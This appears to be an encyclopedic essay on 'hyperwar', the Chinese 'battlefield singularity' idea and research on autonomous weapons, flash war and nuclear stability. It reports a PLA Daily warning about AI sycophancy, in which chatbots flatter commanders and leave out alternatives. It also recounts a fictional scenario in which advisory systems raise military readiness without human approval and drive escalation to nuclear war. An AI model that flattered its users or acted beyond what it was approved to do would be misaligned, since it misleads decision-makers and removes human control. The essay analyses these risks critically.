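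On supply, Allen and Husain replied that robots need only energy and ammunition, not food, medical evacuation or years of training. Allen had some authority on the subject, having taken over 835 bases in Afghanistan and closed 500 of them within a year. But the need for ammunition alone can slow a war down. If the 32 drones in the earlier example were TB2s, they would carry 64 missiles in total by Husain's figures. That is too few for 100 targets even if none missed, so the drones would have to fly home mid-battle to rearm. Building replacements takes even longer. Husain reported that Turkey was building at least one TB2 a week. At that pace, a force that lost 32 in an afternoon might wait more than half a year to replace them.

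Another objection is that a fast decision can be a bad one. Husain replies most fully by sketching how an AI might plan a battle. The software divides the battlefield into cells and uses sensors to list each side's weapons in every cell. It calculates how far each weapon can reach in a given time and the ratio of the two sides' strength in each cell. Then it looks for the plan that does the most damage with the least movement and the fewest losses, and it can improve by playing against itself millions of times. Husain noted that no human staff could keep up with thousands of changing ratios.

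The weak point is the list of weapons, which may be incomplete. If ten tanks face five, the software calculates a two-to-one advantage. But if the enemy has hidden another ten in a forest, the attackers are outnumbered three to two, and faster software only brings their defeat sooner. Playing against itself would not reveal the mistake, because the program would be learning the rules of its own simulation. As proof of AI's skill in action, Husain offered a 2020 DARPA tournament in which an AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights (he gave the score as 5–1). That contest had a similar weakness, because the AI always knew exactly where its opponent was, which a real pilot often does not.

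Husain was also selling AI. He was open about this, and his author notes name his company, SparkCognition. He treated its work as experience that his critics lacked, writing that its software had beaten human performance at deciding when to abort a takeoff and had done "amazingly well" in simulated air defense. He published no figures for either in the *PRISM* article, where he also urged the Pentagon to pay start-ups more, cut the paperwork that keeps young companies out, and buy from them directly rather than through large contractors. Some of this may be sensible policy, and a commercial interest does not make an argument false. But the people best placed to say how well military AI worked were often the people selling it, and this problem grew after 2022, when defense start-ups took up the case for speed.

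Neither man is known to have publicly revisited the 2017 forecasts in 2025 or 2026. In *Hyperwar, artificial intelligence, and Homo sapiens*, Kasapoğlu (2025), an outside analyst, compared them with the war in Ukraine. He found AI helping to identify targets, sort intelligence and guide drones, and he still expected hyperwar to come. So far, though, drones had produced "a new warrior class" of human operators rather than autonomous killer robots. This casts some doubt on the claim that population counts for less, because an army that depends on drone operators has to find and train them.

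A later exercise partly resembled the opening vignette. In May 2026 Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that an autonomous swarm had sunk the decommissioned frigate USS *Simpson* during an exercise, the first time a swarm had sunk a US warship. The *Simpson* was a target with no crew, so the exercise did not test whether a swarm could outpace sailors defending their ship. The Navy also found that its ships had no dedicated staff to coordinate the robots.

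## Chinese military writing on a "battlefield singularity"

Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College, part of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), described something very like hyperwar 16 months before Allen and Husain did. Chen's article, "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game", appeared on the news site China Military Online on March 18, 2016. Three days earlier, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had completed its match victory over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

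Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) includes an English translation of Chen's key passage, and Big Think ran that part of the book under a headline beginning *Hyperwar*. Chen predicted that AI and "human-machine integration" would keep speeding up combat until it reached a "singularity". The human brain would then be unable to handle the changing battlefield, and people would have to "give up most of the decision-making power" to highly intelligent machines.

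Elsa Kania's study *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) made the idea widely known in English. It gives the Chinese word as 奇点, which just means "singularity". The phrase "battlefield singularity" is probably Kania's own, since Chen mentions the battlefield and the singularity separately in the translated passage.

In writing about technology, "the singularity" usually means the moment when machines become more intelligent than people and begin to improve themselves. Chen's version requires only that machines decide faster than a staff of officers, and well enough that an army gains by letting them. Suppose a headquarters can make 60 decisions an hour. The staff keeps up if the battle requires 50, but if it requires 80, the staff falls 20 behind every hour, and after four hours it is working on questions that are an hour old. Even if the pace rises gradually, the staff stops keeping up quite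 suddenly. Adding officers can delay this, but not when a single decision has to be made within seconds.

By Kania's account of the article, Chen expected commanders to move from "in" the loop to "on" it, keeping final authority without taking part in each decision. Machines would do most of the fighting, while people remained planners, administrators and commanders. This is closer to a supervised air-defense battery on an enormous scale than to a war without people. Chen also listed human-machine integration among the causes of the speedup. In 2016 Robert Work presented much the same idea as the alternative to "Terminators".

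### Intelligentized warfare

Chen's prediction is part of a larger Chinese theory of how war changes. *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (Iida, 2020), a Japanese survey of PLA writing on AI, begins with a strategy textbook that China's Academy of Military Science published in 2013. According to the textbook, war is made of matter, energy and information. "Mechanized" war used matter and energy to destroy the enemy's people and equipment. In "informatized" war, information technology becomes essential, and in "intelligentized" war AI becomes just as essential.

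Major General Wang Kebin, who had run the PLA's informatization department, divided the more recent changes into digitalization, networking and intelligentization. Kania explains that the PLA wanted intelligentization because it had trouble processing all the data from the computers it had put into its equipment and begun to connect. AI could sort the data at machine speed and help commanders decide sooner.

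The theory of intelligentized warfare is older than AlphaGo. Pang Hongliang, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University, had been writing about it since the early 2000s. It also draws heavily on American sources. PLA researchers followed the Third Offset closely and studied Deep Green, a mid-2000s DARPA program to build software that would suggest courses of action to a commander and predict their results. According to Kania, they seem to have taken most of their terms for human-machine teamwork from American writing, without always defining them clearly.

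Fear of the United States was part of the appeal. The PLA had struggled to keep up with the previous revolution in information technology and worried about another "generational gap". In 2017, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, urged it to overtake on the bend, meaning to pass a rival while technology is changing. "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" he warned. Work had made a similar argument about America's competitors in 2016.

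### AlphaGo as evidence about command

Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, describes how AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network, a policy network that chose moves and a value network that judged how good a position was. The program learned from the games of human experts and then by playing against itself.

A commander does something similar when he considers possible actions and judges where each would leave his forces. In June 2017, two writers in PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, compared the board to the battlefield and the player to a commander planning strategies. Soon after Lee's defeat, the journal *China Military Science* had published a summary of a workshop on what the match meant for command. The participants were from the Academy of Military Science, which advises the Central Military Commission, and two of the PLA's universities. Kania concluded that a game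 had influenced Chinese military thinking about AI more than any war had.

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, China's top player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Ke said some of its moves would never occur in a game between people. Chinese censors banned websites from streaming the match live, perhaps because Google was hosting it. The result also reminded the PLA of American skill in AI. Days later, Zhu (2017) wrote in *AI and the next revolution in military defense* that the victory was a sign that AI would be at the center of the next industrial revolution. Zhu, who directed a strategic studies center at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, also asked what to do about the dangers of using AI inappropriately in defense.

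The AlphaGo matches were weaker evidence about war than many of these writers thought. Go players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and no stone can be a decoy. AlphaGo could practice against itself because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, but nobody has a perfect simulation of war. The PLA also lacked recent combat experience, and Kania thought it might struggle to collect the data on its own and its opponents' forces needed to train military software.

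Go players also take turns, so a program that finds its move in one second still has to wait for its opponent. AlphaGo won because it chose better moves. Its victories are therefore some evidence about whether an army could trust machines with command, but almost none about Chen's other claim, that combat will become too fast for the brain.

### Kania's study

Kania's study appeared on November 28, 2017. She was an adjunct fellow at CNAS, Scharre's think tank, and he wrote the preface. She relied mainly on public Chinese-language sources, including press articles, government plans, military journals and patents, and she also talked to PLA academics. These sources show what Chinese officers were discussing, but they are poor evidence of what the PLA had built. Kania acknowledged that she could not judge how sophisticated its reported systems were.

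Her summary stated that "certain PLA thinkers" expected a singularity on the battlefield. The plural is doubtful, because all four endnotes supporting the idea cite Chen's article, as does the one in *数字化*, which she had published in The Strategy Bridge that June. She may have heard the idea from other officers too, but Chen is the only one she cites.

The study gives ample evidence that other Chinese officers thought differently. Liu, who outranked most of the writers Kania cites, expected the highest form of future intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine, and the PLA was funding research on combining the two. In September 2017 an article on China Military Online called for "cool thinking" about AI, and Kania reports a view within the PLA that AI is not "all powerful". Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had applied for a patent on a system that would let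 one person control several drones, which would keep a person involved.

Kania argued that the PLA's command culture could make it either more or less willing to rely on machines. Its senior officers distrust their subordinates and are reluctant to delegate. Better communications had made this worse, because commanders could now skip several ranks and direct a small unit or even a single weapon themselves. Such commanders might prefer machines to subordinates they don't trust, but they might also be unwilling to give up control to a machine, especially in an army that belongs to the Communist Party and not to the state. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they criticized the Party, one sign of how little tolerance there was for software that produced unapproved political statements.

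She thought the PLA might be less opposed than the US military to taking people out of the loop, partly because Chinese officers had discussed the legal and ethical problems much less. But she also thought the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon.

### How representative was Chen?

In 2017 the PLA had no official doctrine on AI for Chen to represent. Kania wrote in her notes that the PLA did not appear to have a formal strategy for AI or an agreed theory of AI in war, and that its officers probably had no consensus on taking people out of the loop.

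Intelligentization itself became official. Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces in his report to the Communist Party's congress in October 2022. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, counted 132 articles on intelligentization among 370 from PLA Daily in 2023, and 40 on decision-making. So Chinese officers were often writing about AI in command, but these counts don't show that they agreed with Chen.

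Iida's survey suggests that most writers did not go quite as far as Chen. In the writing he reviewed, the expected norm was "human-machine joint decision-making", in which AI and a human commander make up for each other's weaknesses. Unmanned weapons would do most of the fighting at the front, and people would move to the rear to set strategy and direct campaigns. Chen also expected people to command and machines to fight, so the views differ mainly on who makes the many decisions in between. Chen expected people to surrender most of these decisions because they would be too slow, while the more common view was that people would share them with AI.

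Some Chinese civilian scholars were more skeptical. Jia and Wang (2020), who worked at universities in Beijing, treated current AI in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* as a tool that processes data according to clear rules. They agreed that AI speeds up the "Boyd cycle" (the OODA loop), but expected it to produce a better version of informatized war, with more decentralized networks and cheaper unmanned weapons. They also thought it would strengthen conventional deterrence without upsetting the stability based on nuclear weapons, which is nearly the opposite of Scharre's worry. Their argument is reasonable if nuclear forces stay hidden and survivable, but deterrence would not by itself prevent an accident between two countries' machines.

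### The phrase in English

Scharre took up the phrase in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). He wrote that Chinese military academics "have speculated" about a singularity, which is fair except that he refers to more than one academic. But the sentence comes just after a claim that armed forces around the world are racing to build more autonomous weapons, so a reader could easily take the speculation as evidence of the race.

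*Four Battlegrounds* was more careful. Scharre named Chen, quoted him and pointed out that Allen and Husain had described a similar future. He also explained why human commanders might be unable to control very large numbers of drones, even if they could keep up with the speed of combat. A military unit usually consists of three to five smaller ones, because a person cannot direct a hundred subordinates at once. AI could coordinate thousands of drones that each move independently, and an army organized that way might have little need for its layers of officers. Scharre thought such a change was probably decades away, if it came at all, and that a war beyond human control was unlikely in the near or medium term.

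Scharre kept to that estimate in October 2025, when he told Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, how the change might happen. He said machine control, so far confined mainly to missile defense, could grow over several decades until thousands of drones on each side fought along an entire front. People might still adjust the general guidance, like a coach on the sidelines, but they could not intervene in real time. The commanders in Chen's article have a similar role. Scharre also described the singularity as a point where people are "completely out of the loop", which goes further than Chen did.

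Scharre's timescale depends more on armies than on software. He said that armed forces are conservative, citing cavalry officers who were unenthusiastic about tanks, and that they cannot know what works until they fight. He also disputed the idea of an AI "arms race" between the United States and China, because AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. In his view, the two countries are competing over who can put the technology to use. The weakness of his timescale is that war can make armies change quickly. By his own account, armies adapted their tactics to the firepower of the First World War in three and a half years.

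### Speculation or plan?

A skeptic could say that Western writers turned one man's speculation into a Chinese plan, and some press coverage fits that criticism. Shephard Media's *China’s AI revolution threatens US* described Kania's study as being about an AI superpower that could "effectively destroy the American military by 2030". In the study, 2030 is the year by which China hoped to lead the world in AI innovation, a goal from a mostly civilian plan. The Washington Times (2019) reported a PLA Daily essay by Li Minghai in a similar style, with sentences about what AI "will allow the PLA" to do, including one about unmanned aircraft that would rapidly defeat all advanced fighters.

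Academic editors can also present one Chinese officer's views as China's. One journal published an English-language essay by a Chinese colonel, Liu Xiaoguang, and described it as offering an insight into "the Chinese views on the future wars". Liu argued that the trend toward military AI is hard to resist, whether countries embrace it or merely accept it. Many American officers have written the same thing, and few readers would assume that any one of them spoke for the United States.

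The charge is much weaker against Kania and Scharre. They used words such as "certain", "some" and "speculated", and Kania's notes show that there was no consensus. But she put an idea that takes up about a page of her study into its title. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute then posted the study's summary on its website under that title. Many more people must have seen the title than the notes.

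The best answer to the charge is that the wider program was real, even if the singularity was only an idea. China had a national AI plan that covered command decisions, senior officers who wanted to apply it, and money for research. Chen's article also appeared on an official military site, so his superiors presumably accepted discussion of the idea. This evidence justifies taking intelligentization seriously as a policy, but it does not show that the PLA intended to hand most of its decisions to machines.

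The exaggeration matters because each country uses the other's writing as a reason to hurry. PLA authors cited the Third Offset and warned of a "technological surprise attack". Kania's study, which drew on those authors, advised the US military to prepare for a future without technological superiority. It also recommended exploring ways to reduce the risks to strategic stability, though that recommendation is less likely to get press coverage.

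### Trust in AI after 2023

More recent Chinese military writing has dealt less with speed than with whether commanders can rely on AI. Zhang's *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was part of a series in the newspaper *People's Navy* meant to help sailors understand intelligentized warfare. Zhang called AI an important force for improvement but also discussed what it cannot do.

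On New Year's Eve 2024, PLA Daily published a stronger warning. According to PTI, an Indian news agency, the article said that AI must remain "a tool guided by human judgment" and should work alongside commanders, "enhancing rather than replacing human agency". The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) reported that the reason was AI's lack of self-awareness. This objection is slightly odd, since AlphaGo beat Ke Jie without self-awareness. The article's other concern, accountability, is harder to dismiss, because an army cannot put a program on trial.

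Three weeks later the same newspaper returned to the long-term future with *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025). The article considered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking. Hu Xiaofeng, an expert on war games at the National Defense University, had lectured on Deep Green in 2016. According to the introduction to the English translation, Americans often cite China as a reason to race toward such AI.

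Another PLA Daily article, reported by the South China Morning Post, warned about "AI sycophancy", the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train these systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A commander who already favors an attack might therefore get an assessment that supports it and omits the alternatives. The risk is greater in an army with centralized decision-making, because a general whose staff rarely disagree with him would not get disagreement from the software either.

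The Soviet Union had a version of this problem in the 1980s. Scharre told Rodriguez about VRYAN, a Soviet computer system that was supposed to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. The KGB judged its officers by how much information they sent in, so officers who wanted to satisfy their superiors filled the system with worthless reports and false data. A sycophantic chatbot can produce this kind of distortion without people feeding it bad data.

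The PLA has kept building such tools despite these doubts. 1001rss' *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*, an aggregator's copy of a news story, describes an AI agent that reportedly assisted battalion commanders during a simulated amphibious assault. The headline claims far more than one exercise could show, and an assistant for commanders falls far short of Chen's singularity. Fast software is also of little use to a commander whose forces cannot share data with it. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study published in March 2026 (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), identified integration as the key to the PLA's goals for intelligentization.

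The Taiwanese analysts Chai and Hsieh (2024), in *The Development and Challenges of China’s Military Intelligentization*, judged that American technology restrictions and other problems would keep China behind the United States in military AI in the short term. They expected the PLA to compensate by concentrating on particular kinds of operation and finding new uses for its existing equipment.

Beijing has repeatedly said that AI should not replace people in battlefield decisions, according to the South China Morning Post. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. An essay in Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news site, had earlier called for an international law on turning AI into weapons. The Party has always insisted on controlling the army, so these statements fit its own interests, which makes them more believable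 than a purely moral promise would be.

They are also vague about which decisions they cover. A general who approves a plan and then lets machines make thousands of choices has arguably kept the decision in human hands while doing roughly what Chen predicted. If he tells his staff to check the software for flattery and missing alternatives, the checking could take up the time the software was supposed to save.

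## Research programs on AI and strategic stability, 2017 to 2021

Between 2017 and 2021, scholars and research institutes took up Scharre's warning about flash war and studied how automation could turn a crisis into a war, especially a nuclear one. With no such war to observe, they relied on Cold War history, expert workshops, games and invented scenarios.

In 2017, the physicist Jürgen Altmann, who had worked with Gubrud, and the political scientist Frank Sauer published one of the first full studies of autonomous weapons and strategic stability in the journal *Survival*. They had tried out parts of the argument in a blog post. They asked whether autonomous weapons would start an arms race and make countries in a crisis more likely to fight, using the Cold War and the spread of remotely piloted drones as evidence. Both belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and wanted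 a ban on the weapons.

They expected an arms race because autonomous weapons are much easier to get than nuclear weapons, which require ores, centrifuges and a huge state effort. Autonomous weapons need mostly civilian parts and some software, which a spy can copy. By their count, the number of countries developing armed drones had risen from two to ten between 2001 and 2016.

### From a false alarm to a war

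Altmann and Sauer illustrated the danger in a crisis by imagining two hostile swarms of drones close to each other. Each swarm has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, because the side that waits may lose its drones before they can fire. A malfunction, a sudden turn or sunlight that looks like a rocket flame could then start the shooting. The Cold War had false alarms too, but missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, so people had time to check.

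This explains how shooting could start by accident, but not why two governments would then fight a war over drones. Altmann and Sauer's best answer was that small drones could damage the antennas, sensors and air intakes that nuclear forces depend on. Even a government that did not believe a swarm could disarm it might become more nervous because an attempt was possible. They accepted that none of this applies when only one side has such weapons.

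Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who had counted supervised weapons with Scharre, published "When Speed Kills" in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2019. He used classic research on deterrence and examples from military history to ask how autonomous weapons might affect arms races, crises and escalation during a war. He treated the speed of these weapons and the loss of human control over them as separate problems. He thought speed could make leaders fear a quick defeat, which would give them a reason to strike first. He also stressed that these effects were uncertain, partly because no government can see how a rival has programmed its weapons.

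Burgess Laird (2020), a RAND researcher, applied similar ideas to Russia in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, imagining a war in the Baltics around 2030. NATO sends swarms against air defenses and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic Sea, as an ordinary part of driving out an invasion. But Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Russian leaders might conclude that the United States was trying to disarm them, and might use their nuclear weapons while they still could.

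Laird's scenario connects fast fighting to political escalation, a link earlier writers often left out. It doesn't depend on swarms, since cruise missiles could hit the same command posts, and Laird noted that Russia already saw American precision weapons as this kind of threat. His remark about the OODA loop is more original. He wrote that getting inside the loop of a nuclear-armed country is more dangerous than doing it to Iraq or Serbia, because an enemy with no time to think may resort to its most powerful weapons. He also worried that if a commander slows an attack to hint that he is willing to talk, a program designed to exploit every opportunity may treat the lull as a chance to attack harder.

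### Nuclear forces

In May and June 2017, RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, held workshops on AI and nuclear war with government officials and experts from nuclear security, AI and industry. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), RAND concluded that AI could undermine a country's sense of security even if it only modestly improved an enemy's ability to combine data on where that country's missiles are. China, Russia and North Korea move missiles on mobile launchers so that an enemy cannot destroy them all at once.

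A hypothetical example shows why a modest improvement could matter. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average five survive, and the attacker has only about a 0.5 percent chance of destroying them all. If AI raises the 90 percent to 98, one launcher survives on average, and the chance of destroying them all rises to about 36 percent. The country might respond by building more missiles, or by planning to fire them at the first warning.

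This argument doesn't depend on fast weapons. The country could have years to watch the attacker's software improve and still end up with a more dangerous policy. RAND also discussed a slow autonomous weapon, Status-6, a planned Russian underwater drone that would cross the ocean on its own at perhaps 100 kilometers an hour and strike the American coast after a US first strike. At that speed, a journey of 6,000 kilometers would take two and a half days. A government that trusts such a weapon to retaliate arguably has less need to launch its missiles in a hurry. RAND's experts also thought that AI could prevent misunderstandings by better analyzing an opponent's behavior, and that it might eventually make fewer mistakes than people.

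SIPRI, the Swedish institute that had surveyed autonomous weapons in 2017, looked at how these risks differed by region. SIPRI (2019) published its first volume, on Europe and North America, in May. Saalman (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, collected East Asian views and paid much attention to cyberattacks as well as strategic weapons. A South Asian volume and a final report followed in 2020. In the final report, SIPRI found that AI could strengthen or weaken stability, depending on how countries used it. It also warned that a government might take dangerous steps just because it believed a rival's AI threatened its nuclear forces. Because that belief could be false, exaggerated claims about military AI may cause some of the harm that people fear from the technology itself.

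UNIDIR concentrated on accidents. In a 2016 paper on safety and unintentional risk, it drew on studies of failures in other hazardous technologies, as Borrie had done in his earlier work at the institute. It concluded that autonomous weapons would sometimes fail in ways nobody intended, and that governments should consider this risk alongside the legal and ethical ones. By 2017 UNIDIR was also using the term "flash war".

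In 2020 James Johnson, then at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, reached a much firmer conclusion than SIPRI. He argued that software which advises leaders on strategy would be "fundamentally destabilizing", because it would replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. This seems too sweeping, since a program that showed Petrov's superiors how often new satellites give false alarms would have made them safer.

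### A flash war with people in charge

Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), had already written a story about the kind of software Johnson feared. *The Machine Beneath* describes a "flash war" between the United States and China on May 17, 2024. Neither side has fully autonomous weapons, and leaders approve every attack, but both sides rely on software that analyzes the strategic situation and recommends what to do. The American system is called EARS and the Chinese one AMAS.

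| Time | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| 4:35 | A Vietnamese fishing boat collides with a Chinese ship in the South China Sea. The ship sinks with secret weapons equipment aboard |
| 4:47 | EARS reports Chinese cyber intrusions, ship movements and activity in logistics, satellites and power systems |
| 5:05 | AMAS reports a surge in communications between American headquarters |
| 5:15 | US leaders follow EARS's advice and order a show of force |
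| 5:20 | Chinese leaders follow AMAS's advice and approve a preemptive strike |
| 7 seconds later | EARS warns that missiles will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds, and recommends a limited nuclear strike |
| 6:24 | The nuclear exchange is over, with millions dead |

China has allowed AMAS to raise the readiness of its logistics, satellites, cyber forces and power supply without human approval, because none of these steps kills people. EARS interprets this activity as preparation for an attack. When American officials begin to discuss it, AMAS treats their conversations as evidence of an American attack. Each system raises the other's assessment of the threat, much as the two booksellers' programs raised each other's prices.

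This usefully adds to the idea of flash war by showing that a rule against autonomous killing would not be enough. The ending is less convincing, because the Chinese leaders have 45 minutes between the collision and their strike, enough time to telephone Washington, but nobody does. Price and colleagues compared the leaders' trust in the software to a driver's trust in a map application. Drivers follow such directions without thinking, but a wrong turn delays them by ten minutes, and most heads of government would probably hesitate longer before attacking a nuclear power.

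### How autonomy could calm a crisis

Nathan Leys, then a law student at Yale, was one of the few writers in this period to take the opposite possibility seriously. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018), he worked through five invented crises, each modeled partly on real ones.

In one of them, a Russian air-defense battery near Syria shoots down a Turkish jet carrying several politicians. Russia blames a malfunction in its automatic targeting. Turkey, a NATO member, demands American military action. Nobody can check Russia's story, but Leys argued that this could help the United States avoid a war it doesn't want, because it can call the shooting an accident and ask for inspections and a withdrawal of the batteries. If there is no one to blame, he wrote, "there is no one to bomb". He admitted that leaders might blame the battery's owner anyway. The excuse could also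 lose credibility, since a government that attacks on purpose can claim a malfunction too.

In another of Leys's scenarios, an American fighter flies through disputed airspace over the South China Sea, escorted by four autonomous aircraft. A Chinese drone comes too close, and one of the escorts rams it. Leys thought both countries would find a collision between drones easier to accept than a pilot's death. He contrasted the public outcry when Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December. But leaders who risk no pilots may send more patrols, so crises could become "more likely but less dangerous".

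That is an improvement only if the chance of escalation per encounter falls by a larger factor than the number of encounters rises. For example, ten encounters a year, each with a 2 percent chance of serious escalation, give an expected 0.2 escalations a year. If unmanned patrols halve the chance but quadruple the encounters, the expected number doubles to 0.4.

Two of Leys's other scenarios have mixed results. If robots replaced American soldiers on the border between the two Koreas, South Korea might doubt that the United States would fight for it. The soldiers reassure South Korea partly because an attacker would have to kill them, and the American public would then demand a response. Stealthy autonomous aircraft could also make it easier to enforce a "red line" against a dictator who is killing protesters. Leys thought this might make other American promises more believable, but it could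 also push rivals to build such aircraft sooner.

In his darkest scenario, an American drone fires first at a Chinese radar, and the clash destroys both machines along with the records that could explain it. The two countries then wreck each other's communications satellites. Two weeks later they agree to a ceasefire, but an American robot submarine, out of contact and still following its orders, sinks a Chinese cruiser, and China walks out of the talks. The submarine breaks the ceasefire because nobody can call it back, and this could happen even if it were very slow. Horowitz's distinction between speed and control helps here, because a faster radio link might solve this problem but would do little for two swarms a few seconds apart.

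### RAND's 2020 wargame

RAND's study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) used a wargame to examine whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions at that speed. Players took the parts of governments in a fictional crisis. In the scenario, which lead author Yuna Wong described in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China has become the dominant power in East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance it, and all sides have AI and autonomous systems.

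The two sides automated different things. China gave many battlefield decisions to AI, including a central advisory system called Laoshi, but still used crewed ships and submarines. The United States and Japan kept most decisions with people and sent mainly unmanned vehicles. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, published an account of the moves in December 2020:

- China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, with little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
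- The United States and Japan held a large exercise near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defenses to fully automatic. China watched and did nothing.
- On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
- China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an unmanned cargo ship.
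- The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their unmanned aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths.
- China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

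Wong said the players' mood changed completely once people had died. Before the game, her team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. For a while that nearly happened, but the lack of deaths in the early losses was dangerous. China could sink a cargo ship and shoot down aircraft without killing anybody, so each step seemed safe until the other side decided it would tolerate no more.

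RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game. This is hard to see in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, where the worst steps look like decisions that people had time to discuss. The single destroyer confused the Americans because they did not understand the AI's reasoning, and a slower decision would have confused them just as much. RAND's other findings fit the moves better. Players used automatic settings to show resolve, much as a government might put its forces on alert, and RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals.

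RAND also compared ways of combining people and machines, and judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, as on the American and Japanese side. It considered China's arrangement, in which machines decide and people are in the line of fire, the most dangerous. In the game, however, the safer approach left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves.

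Wong defended games in general as a way to reveal dangers that nobody had thought of, but a single game cannot show how likely a danger is. A crisis that escalates in one game out of ten could escalate in the only one played. RAND also had no second group play the same crisis without AI, so it could not tell whether players would have escalated anyway. A better test would use many games and assign the AI capabilities at random. *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran along these lines in 2023, partly to examine fears of "flash wars".

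### CNA's dissent

Lawrence Lewis of CNA, a research organization that works mainly for the US Navy, thought much of the public debate was about the wrong risks. He compared the debate to safety at BP, which required staff to put lids on their coffee cups but still had the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, Lewis (2018) examined four common fears: that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for them, and that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. He concluded that these fears did not match either the technology or the way armed forces use weapons.

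Lewis's argument about armed forces is the stronger half of his case. Before anyone pulls the trigger, lawyers have reviewed the weapon, engineers have tested it, commanders have set rules of engagement, and planners have chosen where and when to use it. People can control a weapon at all these stages, so removing the person at the trigger does not remove human control. His evidence came from Afghanistan, where NATO forces reduced the civilian deaths they caused partly by making important decisions earlier. For instance, they studied what normal life in an area looked like before an operation began. Soldiers then had fewer judgments to make under fire.

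The technological half of Lewis's argument has held up poorly. He dismissed the fear of an AI catastrophe because it depended on general AI, which he considered distant, if possible at all, and he cited one researcher's estimate of 50 to 250 years. By late 2026 the same AI models could write large programs, prove major theorems and break into well-defended computer networks.

People who cite the CNA study against the idea of flash war are misusing it, because escalation at machine speed was not one of the four fears. Lewis listed a version of flash war among the real risks. He observed that armed forces often correct misunderstandings by talking to one another, and that a weapon operating out of contact has fewer chances to do this. He warned that the result could be "inadvertent actions leading to escalation between States".

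His general argument still challenges the flash war literature, which often describes two weapons meeting without considering the decisions that put them there. A navy can, for example, keep its armed drones 50 kilometers from a rival's, or arm its drones only in wartime.

The best reply is that these controls work only on one's own forces. Altmann and Sauer's swarms are dangerous because of how they react to each other, which neither side can discover by testing its own swarm. It was also unusually easy to learn from mistakes in Afghanistan, where researchers analyzed several hundred incidents and commanders changed their tactics over years, against an enemy without autonomous weapons. Two nuclear powers might not get the chance to change theirs after a first incident. Lewis also had some faith in slow procurement, since the average American program took 91 months to go from an initial analysis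 of needs to a usable system. But in the *PRISM* story, frightened leaders field EARS before testing is finished.

### Funding and shared sources

Much of this research depended on governments or on foundations interested in arms control. Lewis wrote his study under a US government contract. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation, paid for SIPRI's project, and UNIDIR relies mainly on voluntary contributions from governments. RAND works for the Pentagon, and Wong's colleagues had also developed a strategy game for it to support the 2018 National Defense Strategy. The three officers were serving in the armed forces whose plans they criticized.

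Campaigners for a ban had a reason to stress the dangers, while the Navy's researchers had a reason to play them down. Lewis, the officers and RAND nevertheless all considered unintended escalation a real risk, and their agreement is some evidence that it was.

Their agreement was less independent than it looks, however, because a fairly small group of people kept citing one another. Altmann and Sauer quoted Scharre on swarms and reused the examples of the Amazon textbook and the flash crash. Leys used flash crashes too. The 2010 crash is only one piece of evidence, even if ten papers cite it. Laird cited Scharre and had contributed to RAND's wargame study, and Price and colleagues took the term "flash war" from UNIDIR. Sauer, Horowitz and Borrie all wrote chapters for SIPRI's first volume.

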